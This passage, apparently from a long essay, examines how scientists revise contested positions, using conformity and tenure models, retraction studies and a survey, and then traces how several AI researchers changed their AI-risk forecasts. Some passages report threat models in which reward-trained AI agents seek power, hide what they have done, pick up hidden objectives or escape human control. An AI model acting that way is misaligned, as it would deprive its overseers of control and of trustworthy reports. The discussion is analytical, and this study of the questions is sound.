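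The conditions made changing one's mind about as easy as it could be, since participants were answering a survey and most were judging other people's work. McDiarmid did ask them to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they wanted each finding to hold up. Among people who started out equally confident, each extra point on that scale went with only about two percentage points more confidence at the end. But wanting a finding to be true is a much weaker tie than having built a laboratory around it, and nobody in the study had to tell their colleagues they had been wrong.

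## How do peers and careers hold a position in place or release it?

A scientist who gives up a public position, unlike the psychologists in McDiarmid's survey, has to face colleagues who still hold it, and may have a job, grant or reputation that depends on it. Researchers can't rerun a scientific dispute with different colleagues, so much of the work on peer pressure consists of mathematical models. The harm a scientist suffers by admitting an error is easier to measure, and researchers have tried to do so with surveys and citation counts.

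### When scientists watch each other

Larry Laudan complained that theories of science could explain why scientists agree or why they disagree, but never both. Yet fields often argue for decades and then settle the matter within a few years. To account for this pattern, the economists Brock and Durlauf (1999), in *A formal model of theory choice in science*, supposed that scientists weigh the evidence but also like to agree with one another. In their model, each scientist chooses between an old theory and a new one, and the outcome depends on three quantities:

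- *h*, how much better the new theory looks on the evidence (negative if it looks worse);
- *J*, how strongly scientists prefer the theory that their colleagues accept;
- β, how similar scientists' personal judgements are, with a low β meaning that they differ widely.

Average opinion, *m*, runs from −1, when everyone rejects the new theory, to +1, when everyone accepts it. It settles where

$$m=\tanh(\beta h+\beta J m)$$

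The *m* on the right is what scientists expect their colleagues to think, and the *m* on the left is the opinion that results. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that keeps *m* between −1 and +1. If βJ is below 1, only one value of *m* solves the equation, and the majority sides with the evidence. If βJ is above 1 and the evidence is not too one-sided, there are two stable outcomes, one where most scientists accept the new theory and one where most reject it. Which one the field reaches depends on where opinion started.

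Suppose that βJ is 1.5 and the field begins by rejecting the new theory. As evidence accumulates, the share of scientists who accept the theory changes like this:

| Evidence for the new theory (βh) | Acceptance if scientists ignored each other | Acceptance with conformity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 57% | 12% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 18% |
| 0.21 | 60% | 96% |

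The old majority can survive until βh reaches just under 0.21, when about 21% of the field has converted. With more evidence than that, the equation has only one solution, in which 96% accept the new theory.

The last step in the table is a fifth the size of the others, but more than three quarters of the field converts at that step. Most of those converts could truthfully say that the final result changed their minds, and a historian might well record it as the trigger, but the same result would have had almost no effect if it had come first. Brock and Durlauf make this point about the eclipse of 1919. By then physicists already knew that Newton's theory could not explain Mercury's orbit, and that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, so they had much less reason to resist the starlight measurements.

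The old view can also collapse long after the evidence that caused the collapse appeared. Brock and Durlauf mostly assume that scientists respond to the average opinion of the previous period. Under that rule, if βh has just risen from 0.20 to 0.21, support for the new view grows slowly for dozens of periods and then rises quickly towards 96%. An observer would see opinion shift suddenly with no new result to explain it.

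Once a field has converted, a small setback does not undo the change. If later work weakened the case and βh fell back to 0.20, about 96% of scientists would still accept the new theory, and they would abandon it en masse only if βh fell below −0.21. Conformity keeps the majority view in place whether or not it is right, which is useful when it is. At a βh of 0.21, nearly all conformists end up with the better theory, whereas scientists who ignored each other would split 60 to 40.

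A field is less likely to get stuck if its members judge evidence differently. In the example, if personal judgements were more than one and a half times as spread out, βJ would drop below 1 and the rejecting majority could not last. Brock and Durlauf also consider a field split into two schools whose members care only about agreeing with their own side. The schools can then settle permanently on opposite answers. Each side would look dogmatic to the other, even though both gave the evidence the same weight.

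In another version, leading scientists judge theories on the evidence alone and everyone else tends to follow them, so a few leaders changing their minds can bring over the rest. Brock and Durlauf add that this works only if the leaders have no vested interest in the old theory, which they presumably helped develop.

Brock and Durlauf did not fit the model to data. They thought its pattern of long disagreement and sudden consensus resembled real episodes, and called for historians to examine cases one by one. The resemblance is weak support for the model, because researchers who think independently can produce the same pattern. If most geologists started with similar doubts and saw the same sea-floor profiles, they would have converted at about the same time even if they had never spoken.

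Stronger evidence would be scientists converting sooner when their own colleagues had already converted. The first chemists to adopt the oxygen theory were close to Lavoisier, as the model would predict, but they also heard the arguments first. Messeri's observation that conversion becomes safer as a theory gains respectability also fits the model. Even then, a scientist who cannot check every result may follow colleagues out of good sense rather than timidity, treating the opinion of those who have checked as evidence. Brock and Durlauf acknowledge this possibility, though they chose to treat conformity as unscientific.

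### When believers choose their successors

A false view could last even if colleagues did not influence each other's beliefs, as long as they decided who got a job. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) takes this idea from experiments at the University of Chicago in the 1950s and 1960s. Entomologists put two species of flour beetle in a jar and expected the fitter one to win. One species always died out, but not always the same one. Flour beetles eat eggs, the other species' more readily than their own, so whichever species got ahead tended to get further ahead.

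In the model, some senior scientists hold an old theory and the rest hold a new, more accurate one. Their students adopt their views, and nobody switches later. A randomly chosen senior scientist decides whether each candidate gets tenure, a permanent university post. Senior scientists judge mostly on the quality of the research, but they somewhat favour candidates who share their theory.

Let *p*<sub>N</sub> and *p*<sub>O</sub> be the chances that candidates who hold the new and old theories would get tenure on merit alone. Let *s* be the share of senior scientists who hold the new theory, and let ε be the amount by which favouritism raises an ally's chances and lowers an opponent's. A new-theory candidate then has an advantage of

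$$A=(p_N-p_O)+2\varepsilon(2s-1)$$

The new theory gains ground if A is positive and loses it if A is negative. The first term measures how well research quality reveals which theory is better. Statisticians call it the Youden index, and use it to rate medical tests. The second term is negative as long as the new theory's supporters are in the minority. If ε is no more than half the Youden index, the new theory wins from any starting point. Otherwise it needs a large enough share of senior scientists at the start:

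$$s>\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{p_N-p_O}{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

Suppose that 10% of senior scientists hold the new theory and favouritism is worth ten percentage points. Whether the theory survives depends on how good the field's tests are:

| | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure on merit: new theory / old theory | 60% / 50% | 60% / 30% |
| Tenure with favouritism: new theory / old theory | 52% / 58% | 52% / 38% |
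| Theory that eventually wins | Old | New |

With weak tests, the new theory would have needed the support of more than 25% of senior scientists to survive. Better experiments could let it survive with less. At 10% support, it starts to grow once the gap between the two theories' chances on merit exceeds 16 percentage points. A theory can also win if its supporters train more students. Even with no favouritism, the old theory would take over the field with weak tests if its supporters each trained more than 1.2 times as many students as their rivals.

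There is reasonable evidence for the favouritism itself. Akerlof and Michaillat cite the sociologist Michèle Lamont, who concluded that academics prefer people from their own school of thought at every stage from graduate admissions to tenure. They also cite studies that found similar bias in peer review.

It is harder to show that favouritism has made a false theory persist. Akerlof and Michaillat's best examples of false beliefs that persisted come from medicine. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness with patients bled later. The death rate was 76% higher among those bled early. Yet a leading textbook still recommended a form of bloodletting in 1942.

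Breast surgeons were similarly slow to give up radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation that removes much more tissue than a simple mastectomy. Records from the Cleveland Clinic, published in 1961, showed that it saved no more lives than smaller operations, but it still accounted for 86% of breast cancer surgery in 1968. A randomised trial, which surgeons fiercely opposed, began about ten years after the Cleveland results and confirmed them in 1981.

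Akerlof and Michaillat argue that trainees became surgeons by showing they could perform the existing operation, so evidence against the operation did not affect who joined the profession. That is plausible, but surgeons also distrusted statistics and believed in their own clinical experience, and they might have resisted the trial no matter who had promoted them.

The model assumes, as Planck claimed, that established scientists do not convert. It therefore describes geology in the late 1960s poorly, because opinion there moved much faster than retirements could explain. It better suits slower disputes, in which research cannot easily separate a true theory from a false one. Akerlof and Michaillat call such fields "low-power" in the title of a later version, *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018). Forecasts of a catastrophe that has not happened are about as hard to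 test as any scientific claim, so institutes on either side of the AI dispute could keep hiring people who agree with them for a long time without any result forcing them to stop.

### What admitting an error costs

Scientists seem to overestimate how much a failure will damage their reputation. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) asked 281 published scientists, most of them probably psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a well-regarded finding and blogged about the failures. Half imagined the finding was their own, and half imagined it was someone else's. In some versions the original scientist then posted "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", and in others the scientist questioned the replication and stood by the finding.

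Participants answered 15 questions about the scientist's reputation, such as whether others would suspect bad research practices or refuse to collaborate. Scores ran from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning the most damage. Participants who imagined themselves in trouble gave an average score of 2.87, while those who judged someone else gave 2.24.

| | Scientist admits the error | Scientist defends the finding |
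|---|---|---|
| Damage expected to one's own reputation | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Damage to another scientist's reputation | 2.09 | 2.38 |

Participants expected that admitting an error would barely affect their own reputation, but they judged other people more kindly for admitting one. The benefit was largest on questions about the disputed finding. When a scientist refused to admit the error, participants were more inclined to suspect that the original study had used questionable methods.

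These scores record what people said about an imaginary colleague, and people may be less generous on a hiring committee. Many participants came through Twitter, and Fetterman and Sassenberg think these participants may have been unusually sympathetic to replication. The study had no version without a failed replication, so the scores don't measure how much the failure itself hurts a scientist's reputation.

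Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, reached a similar conclusion with 4,786 American adults, 428 students and 313 researchers. Participants judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to replications than by whether their first results were true. However, *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites survey evidence that scientists' fears about failed replications may be well founded. Both can be right, since a failed replication could damage a reputation and a graceful response could limit the damage.

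Citations show what scientists did rather than what they said they would do. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, studied what happened to researchers' earlier articles after a journal retracted (formally withdrew) one of their papers. They compared each earlier article with others from the same field and year whose citations had followed nearly the same path until the retraction. When someone other than the researchers had reported the problem, citations to the earlier articles fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to the comparison articles, and by 12.5% after five years or more. The researchers had about 26 earlier articles each, so these small losses added up to almost as many citations as the retracted paper had lost.

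When authors had reported the error themselves, their earlier work showed no significant loss of citations. The retracted paper lost more than 80% of its citations whether or not they had reported the error, so other scientists had clearly noticed the retraction. They seem to have stopped trusting the paper but continued to trust authors who reported their own errors.

This does not prove that confessing protects a reputation. Authors reported only 22% of retractions themselves, and Lu and colleagues point out that the self-reported errors may have been more innocent. A scientist who has invented data has more reason to keep quiet than one who discovers a contaminated sample.

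*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) separated retractions for honest mistakes from retractions for misconduct. On average, citations to a scientist's earlier work fell by about 10% after a retraction. Eminent scientists suffered more than less distinguished ones after misconduct, but there was no sign of this after honest mistakes.

That is fairly encouraging for a famous researcher who made an honest forecast and now thinks it was wrong. But these studies measured the judgement of scientists in general, most of whom had no side to defend. Someone who reverses a position in a long dispute also leaves a group of allies, a loss that none of the studies measured. Those allies may have hired the researcher, recommended the researcher's students and spent years defending the same claims. If they see the reversal as a betrayal, the approval of strangers may be little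 consolation.

### Doubts that stay private

Many scientists lose faith in their own work without telling anyone. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which began after the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had reported. Of the 316 scientists surveyed, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and another 14% were not sure whether their doubts counted.

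Survey respondents who had lost confidence each described the case for which they felt most responsible. The loss of confidence was public in only 17% of these cases, or for about one in thirteen of all respondents. Even then, the scientist had usually mentioned it in a later article, a talk or a social media post, where a reader of the original paper might never see it.

| Reason for not going public | Share who gave it |
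|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

Respondents could give several reasons, and they may have found uncertainty easier to admit than fear. Still, uncertainty is a believable explanation. Scientists often need strong evidence to publish a claim, and many apparently want it before withdrawing one too. Until they have it, they can privately think a finding is probably wrong while the published record still shows them as its supporters.

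Rohrer and colleagues also invited psychologists to publish statements about findings they had lost confidence in because of their own mistakes. About 12% of the survey's respondents had a case that met the project's strict conditions, but the team received only 13 statements. In one, Richard Lucas explained that in a study on extraverts, he and a colleague had excluded people who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still found the reason convincing, but realised that he and his colleague would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as they hoped. Scientists can take years to notice this kind of mistake, partly because the reasoning behind each step seems sound at the time.

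The survey spread through social media and mailing lists, so it probably attracted people who already cared about errors, and the percentages may not hold for scientists in general. Forecasters, unlike scientists correcting a published finding, also usually have no co-authors to protect and need no journal's permission. But if two thirds of scientists with doubts about their own data kept quiet because they were not sure enough, forecasters with doubts about the distant future have even more reason to wait. Some researchers who seem entrenched may therefore have doubts they haven't voiced.

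### Careers built on a position

Researchers may have skills at stake as well as the good opinion of colleagues, because some skills are valuable only if a particular theory or method survives. They have less to lose if those skills transfer. Computer vision researchers who gave up hand-designed features could still use their knowledge of images and benchmarks. A surgeon who specialised in radical mastectomy had more to lose, because the evidence was against the operation itself.

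Funding ties people to a question as well as to an answer. A grant commits a laboratory for several years, and its students and staff depend on the next one. If the head of the laboratory decides the question was a mistake, other people may lose their jobs. Funding can also affect who gets to disagree. After star biologists died, for example, fewer outsiders entered fields where the stars' collaborators held more of the grants.

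Employers can also keep researchers from saying publicly that they have changed their minds. Staff may need permission to speak, or may stay quiet out of loyalty to colleagues. Resigning lifts that constraint, as it did for Hinton when he left Google in 2023.

Jeffreys gave up his Cambridge chair in 1958 and rejected continental drift for three more decades. His case counts against the idea that career pressure is the main reason scientists keep a view. If it were, more of them should change their minds after retiring, when they no longer have an employer, grants or hopes of promotion to protect. Retirement may even have made it easier for Jeffreys to keep rejecting drift, since a retired scientist has fewer students and colleagues who bring in unwelcome results.

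A researcher known publicly for one claim keeps that reputation after leaving a job. Journalists and conference organisers will keep asking them to repeat the claim, and each repetition makes a later retreat more conspicuous. But because the press rewards dramatic reversals and ignores small revisions, publicity probably discourages small revisions more.

### What a stake shows about motive

Researchers' opinions may match their jobs because they would lose something by changing their minds, but also because people choose jobs that fit what they already believe. Suppose that 50 young researchers think AI is safe and 50 think it is dangerous. Forty of the first group and ten of the second take jobs at AI companies. Optimists now make up 80% of the researchers inside the companies and 20% of those outside, although nobody has changed their mind and no salary has influenced anyone's opinion.

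Selection can continue after people are hired, because those who disagree with an organisation are more likely to leave it. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes a similar process in research methods. Poor methods can help scientists publish more, and scientists who publish more get better jobs, so the methods spread. The process "requires no conscious strategizing". A whole profession can therefore hold beliefs that suit its interests even if every member is sincere.

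Stakes may still influence what researchers believe. Someone who joins an organisation because of a belief then spends every day with colleagues who share it and has more to lose by giving it up, so the job may keep the belief in place.

Dated statements can help show whether a stake shaped a researcher's view or the view led them to the stake. If a researcher expressed a view years before acquiring a stake in it, the stake cannot have created the view, though it may have helped preserve it. If the view changed soon after the researcher took a new job, the job is a more plausible cause, but they may have applied because their opinion was already shifting. It would be most informative to check whether forecasts changed after researchers gained or lost a stake for reasons unrelated to their views, such as a company's collapse.

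A stake makes a bare statement weaker evidence of what the speaker believes. Suppose that researchers with no stake call AI safe 95% of the time if they think it is, and 5% of the time if they don't. When one of them calls AI safe, the likelihood ratio in favor of their believing it is 19. If a financial interest would lead half of those who privately think AI is dangerous to call it safe, the ratio drops to 1.9, and a listener learns very little from the statement. But if someone with the same interest calls AI dangerous, the ratio in favor of their believing that is still 10. These ratios concern only what the speaker believes, and a stake doesn't change the quality of an argument that listeners can check for themselves.

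People on both sides of the AI dispute have a financial interest in their positions. Optimists at AI companies may own shares that would fall in value if governments restricted the technology, and some, including LeCun, have founded start-ups whose investors expect AI to be useful and manageable. Many pessimists work on grants from donors who consider the risk serious, or at institutes that would be hard to justify if the risk turned out to be small. Both camps also have books to sell, and a book that predicts disaster or mocks such predictions is harder to promote if its author changes sides. Some people have interests on both sides, such as a safety researcher who owns shares in an AI company but owes the job there to fears about its products.

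## Which AI researchers have changed their forecasts, and what changed them?

Geoffrey Hinton was free to speak after he left Google in 2023, but his departure doesn't show whether he had also changed his mind. To find out, we need something he said before he left. We also need earlier statements from anyone else who has become more or less worried.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton, who was 75, said he resigned from Google partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about digital intelligence. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but now he saw AI as a fairly imminent "existential threat". He also said that Google had done nothing wrong, so he does not seem to have left in protest.

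Hinton's earlier statements support part of this account. In 2015 he told Raffi Khatchadourian of *The New Yorker* that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He was evidently still looking to the brain for ideas in December 2022, a few months before he resigned, when he published a paper on the "forward-forward" algorithm. He hoped it was closer to how the brain learns than backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

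But Hinton also said in the 2015 profile that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, so he already doubted that people could control a superior AI eight years before he raised the alarm. He reversed his view of how computers compare with brains but mostly kept his view of the risk, except that he no longer placed it in the distant future.

One of Hinton's reasons was that PaLM, a language model built by Google, could explain why jokes are funny. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in May 2023 that Hinton had told people for years that it would be a long time before AI could do this, and had treated it as a litmus test. Like Jitendra Malik, who had asked for results on real-world images, Hinton had named in advance a result that would impress him.

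He also thought that the models learned remarkably efficiently. They had far fewer connections than a brain, yet he estimated that they held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, so he suspected that backpropagation was a better way to learn than whatever the brain does. But the models' knowledge may show only that they had more data. A language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that.

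Hinton's other argument was that digital models can share what they learn. Many copies of a model can run on different machines, and "whenever one learns anything, all the others know it", whereas a physicist teaching a colleague quantum mechanics faces a long and painful process. Hinton had known this for decades, because it is true of any neural network on a digital computer. He changed his mind partly because he began to take it more seriously, as James Jeans did with the finite energy in an oven.

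His estimate of the risk has been fairly steady since. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In September 2026 he called a 10% chance "not unreasonable" on the BBC, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He may have had a shorter period in mind by then.

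### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio used to be less worried than Hinton. In a January 2016 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he said he was more concerned about people misusing AI than about computers taking over the world. In July 2023, he told the US Senate that human-level AI, which he and others had once thought was decades or even centuries away, could arrive within a few years or decades. The most important event between the two statements was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

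Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that his attitude had to change as well as the evidence. He describes his earlier attitude as "motivated cognition", in which people shut out thoughts that threaten their picture of themselves. A researcher who believes in the value of AI does not want to consider that it might be a disaster. He says this lasted until it "exploded in my face" when he thought about whether his children would have a future.

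Nobody else can check Bengio's account, and it could explain too much worry as well as too little. He applies it to the years when he was unworried. A critic could apply it to the years since, in which he has become famous for his warnings and founded LawZero, a nonprofit whose purpose depends on the risk being real. Thinking about his children presumably gave him no new evidence about AI, but it may have made him examine arguments he had previously avoided.

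In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had not known how to fix the problem, but he now thought that LawZero had found a way, which he calls Scientist AI. Today's leading models learn to pursue objectives, such as pleasing the user, and can pick up hidden objectives as they do. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only make honest, probabilistic predictions about the world. People could use it for research, or to check what more independent AI systems were about to do.

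By September Bengio sounded much gloomier. BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reports that he wanted guardrails like the controls on nuclear arms. In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

These statements are compatible because they concern different parts of the forecast. In January he was talking about whether a safe design is possible, and the later warnings were about what companies and governments are doing. Suppose he had thought there was a 20% chance that someone would find a safe method in time and a 50% chance that companies would then use it, which makes a 10% chance of being saved by it. If his own research raised the first figure to 60% and a year of watching the industry lowered the second to 15%, the overall chance would fall slightly, to 9%, even though he had become much more confident in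 the method.

His new optimism only partly revised his earlier forecast. Even in January he said that a technical solution would not be enough, and that the wrong people could turn a safe method into "a tool of domination". He also hoped to finish the method before other companies' systems became too powerful, so faster progress elsewhere would make the same research less reassuring. His optimism rests on his own organisation's work, and he admits that few others who study catastrophic risk share it.

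### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. On September 9, 2026, he joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he "now" saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a footnote he put the chance at 4% over one year and 15% over three.

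Christiano's argument starts with AI that can do AI research. He thought fully automating this work could take from several months to several years. These systems would then build better ones, and within six months algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies also train AI agents to maximize reward. This might teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done, and he thought recent incidents had shown this was more than a theoretical possibility. If people build superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expects them to lose control of it permanently.

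Paul Christiano was already a pessimist in April 2023. In *My views on "doom"*, published that month, he put the total probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. Semafor described him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop gradually and "be made safe", which makes his statement sound like a reversal when it probably wasn't one.

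Christiano changed his forecast of the timing. If the total were still 22%, his new three-year figure would put about two thirds of it before September 2029. In an October 2023 interview, he gave a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be capable enough to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a star. In November 2026, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

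In the same interview, he said that the risk of takeover in the coming year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported this as a forecast of about 10%. If so, he had raised his estimate from 4% to 10% in two months, which corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. But he may have moved less than the headline suggests, because 4% is also proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%: it is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. On the other hand, he said that the risk would be "significantly more" than 10% if companies pressed on at full speed, and Constantin lists new evidence that he cited, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month.

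One part of Christiano's view may have reversed. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that AI would transform the economy gradually, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. There is no sign yet of such a four-year doubling, so the forecast would fail if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and growth exploded immediately afterwards. He also lost a bet about the pace of AI progress with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more pessimistic researcher. In 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favored Yudkowsky's outlook by a likelihood ratio of at least 2.

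Christiano's new position came with the statement, so it cannot explain views he had published three years earlier. The OpenAI Foundation says he remains an adviser to the US government's AI standards centre, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI. He spoke to Patel as a private citizen, and called for companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. An OpenAI board member has no obvious interest in saying that, so it is fairly good evidence that he believes it.

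### Eliezer Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter

Yudkowsky completely reversed his view of superintelligence before any powerful AI existed. As a teenager in the 1990s, he wanted people to build it as fast as possible. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), he argued that humanity's task was to create something smarter than itself and leave the remaining problems to it. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build such a machine. Within a few years he had concluded that it would probably be fatal unless people first learned to give it the right goals, and he has warned against building it ever since.

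He explained the change in a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. He had assumed that if some actions are truly right, a superintelligence would discover which ones and do them. Then he began to plan for the possibility that no such morality exists, at first only as a fallback while he kept his main view. But this planning required him to think in detail about how to specify an AI's goals. The more he did so, the harder it looked, and the less he believed that good goals would appear by themselves.

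The retrospective essays may have made the change seem neater than it was, but the texts from 1996 to 2001 still exist and show the old view and the first signs of the new one. Neither an experiment nor a debate with a colleague changed his mind. He had an unusual advantage over a surgeon trained in radical mastectomy, because he had founded his own institute and could change its mission instead of leaving it.

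The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected AI to take hundreds of years to eclipse humanity, if it happened at all. In June 2022, he mocked OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *The Economist* for giving confident answers to nonsensical questions. About a year later, at 78, he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He described a series of shocks, from chess programs to recent language models, rather than one decisive result.

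Hofstadter was already afraid in 2014, when he told engineers at a Google meeting that their work terrified him. He feared that human creativity would turn out to be easy to imitate. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, opens her 2019 book on AI with that meeting. In July 2023 he also published an essay in *The Atlantic* harshly criticizing a piece GPT-4 had written in his name, so he had not come to admire everything the models produced. Like Hinton, he changed his mind most about how soon machines would outdo people. Both men fit Planck's principle poorly, since they gave up lifelong expectations in their mid to late seventies.

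### Forecasters who revise in public

Some forecasters change their timelines so often that each change attracts little notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, AI would become superintelligent between late 2027 and mid-2029.

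By then Kokotajlo had already moved his forecasts later. In January his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and all its human software engineers, was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that date up to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update relied heavily on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would take to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the longest tasks it can complete about half the time. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months rather than every five and a half.

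He also used to think an automated coder would have to complete tasks that take a human three years, with 80% reliability. He lowered this to one year after being impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a simple extrapolation in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, this change alone brings his forecast forward by more than six months. Both changes were reasonable, but the second was a judgement about what an automated coder must be able to do, not a measurement of how fast AI is improving.

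In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates, but the next change was large. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its researchers had spent months examining how much AI was speeding up work inside the company. They estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

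Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone must be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a figure that high in November 2026 had been less than 4%. In August Kokotajlo had estimated a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, would arrive before 2029. Now he and his colleagues all expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

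The group said openly that its model had been wrong and published several guesses at the reason. This looks much better than the belief-system defences that Tetlock recorded, but the error was easy to admit because the model had underestimated a danger the group was already warning about, so admitting it strengthened the group's case. The group had also lengthened its timelines while the title of its best-known work still contained a date, which was harder and is better evidence of its willingness to change.

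Ajeya Cotra has mostly revised her forecasts toward faster progress. In 2020, at Open Philanthropy, she estimated that AI able to transform the world would most likely arrive by about 2050, and two years later she moved the date to about 2040. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. She abandoned that forecast seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Opus 4.6 had already reached roughly 12 hours (with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66). She now guessed that the longest time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

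Cotra's January forecast had followed the long-run trend, with a little added in case recent progress was faster. The method was sensible, but it failed because progress followed the recent trend. Missing in the same direction more than once suggests that the correction has been too small. On November 6, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implied superintelligence within a year.

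All these revisions draw on METR's report, which is a weakness because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her article before publishing their own, and Christiano cited the same finding. When several forecasters read each other's drafts and change their forecasts after the same report, their revisions together amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

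Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who also expects superintelligence fairly soon, had a different complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He argued that people should have known roughly what a METR report from inside Anthropic would say, given what the company was already saying about itself. Anyone who expected the result had little reason to change their forecast, so he thought those who changed theirs a lot must have been discounting earlier signs. He also worried that some were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

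### Researchers who became less worried

Revisions in the other direction get less attention. Alexander Turner was the lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which proved that in many settings the best way to pursue most goals involves keeping options open. People who feared AI often cited the theorems in support of instrumental convergence. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that a system trained with rewards does not necessarily come to want reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), he rejected a popular argument that ordinary training would produce secretly scheming AI. He also expressed regret about how he had presented the power-seeking results, which describe ideal agents and provide little information about what training produces.

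Turner remained concerned about AI systems that people deliberately train to pursue goals in the world. Arguments changed his mind, as they did Yudkowsky's, though the two moved in opposite directions. Turner was criticising his own published work, which had brought him considerable recognition. He first expressed his central doubt before he joined Google DeepMind, so the job is unlikely to have caused it.

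In his 2022 argument, Turner also identifies a key disagreement with Christiano, who thinks that training agents to maximise reward could teach them to undermine human control. If researchers could show what a trained system is pursuing, either Turner or Christiano would have to change his mind.

Others became less worried about the next few years without changing their long-term view. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably strong arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by that summer. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he found no such jump, despite much larger training runs. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the longer-run average of about 210 days but slower than the fastest forecasts implied.

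As far as anyone knows, the measurements were accurate and the reasoning was sound. But by March 2026, Cotra was reporting the kind of jump that had not appeared in August. A forecaster can revise correctly in response to each piece of news and still move away from the right answer for a while.

### Why did so many speak out in September 2026?

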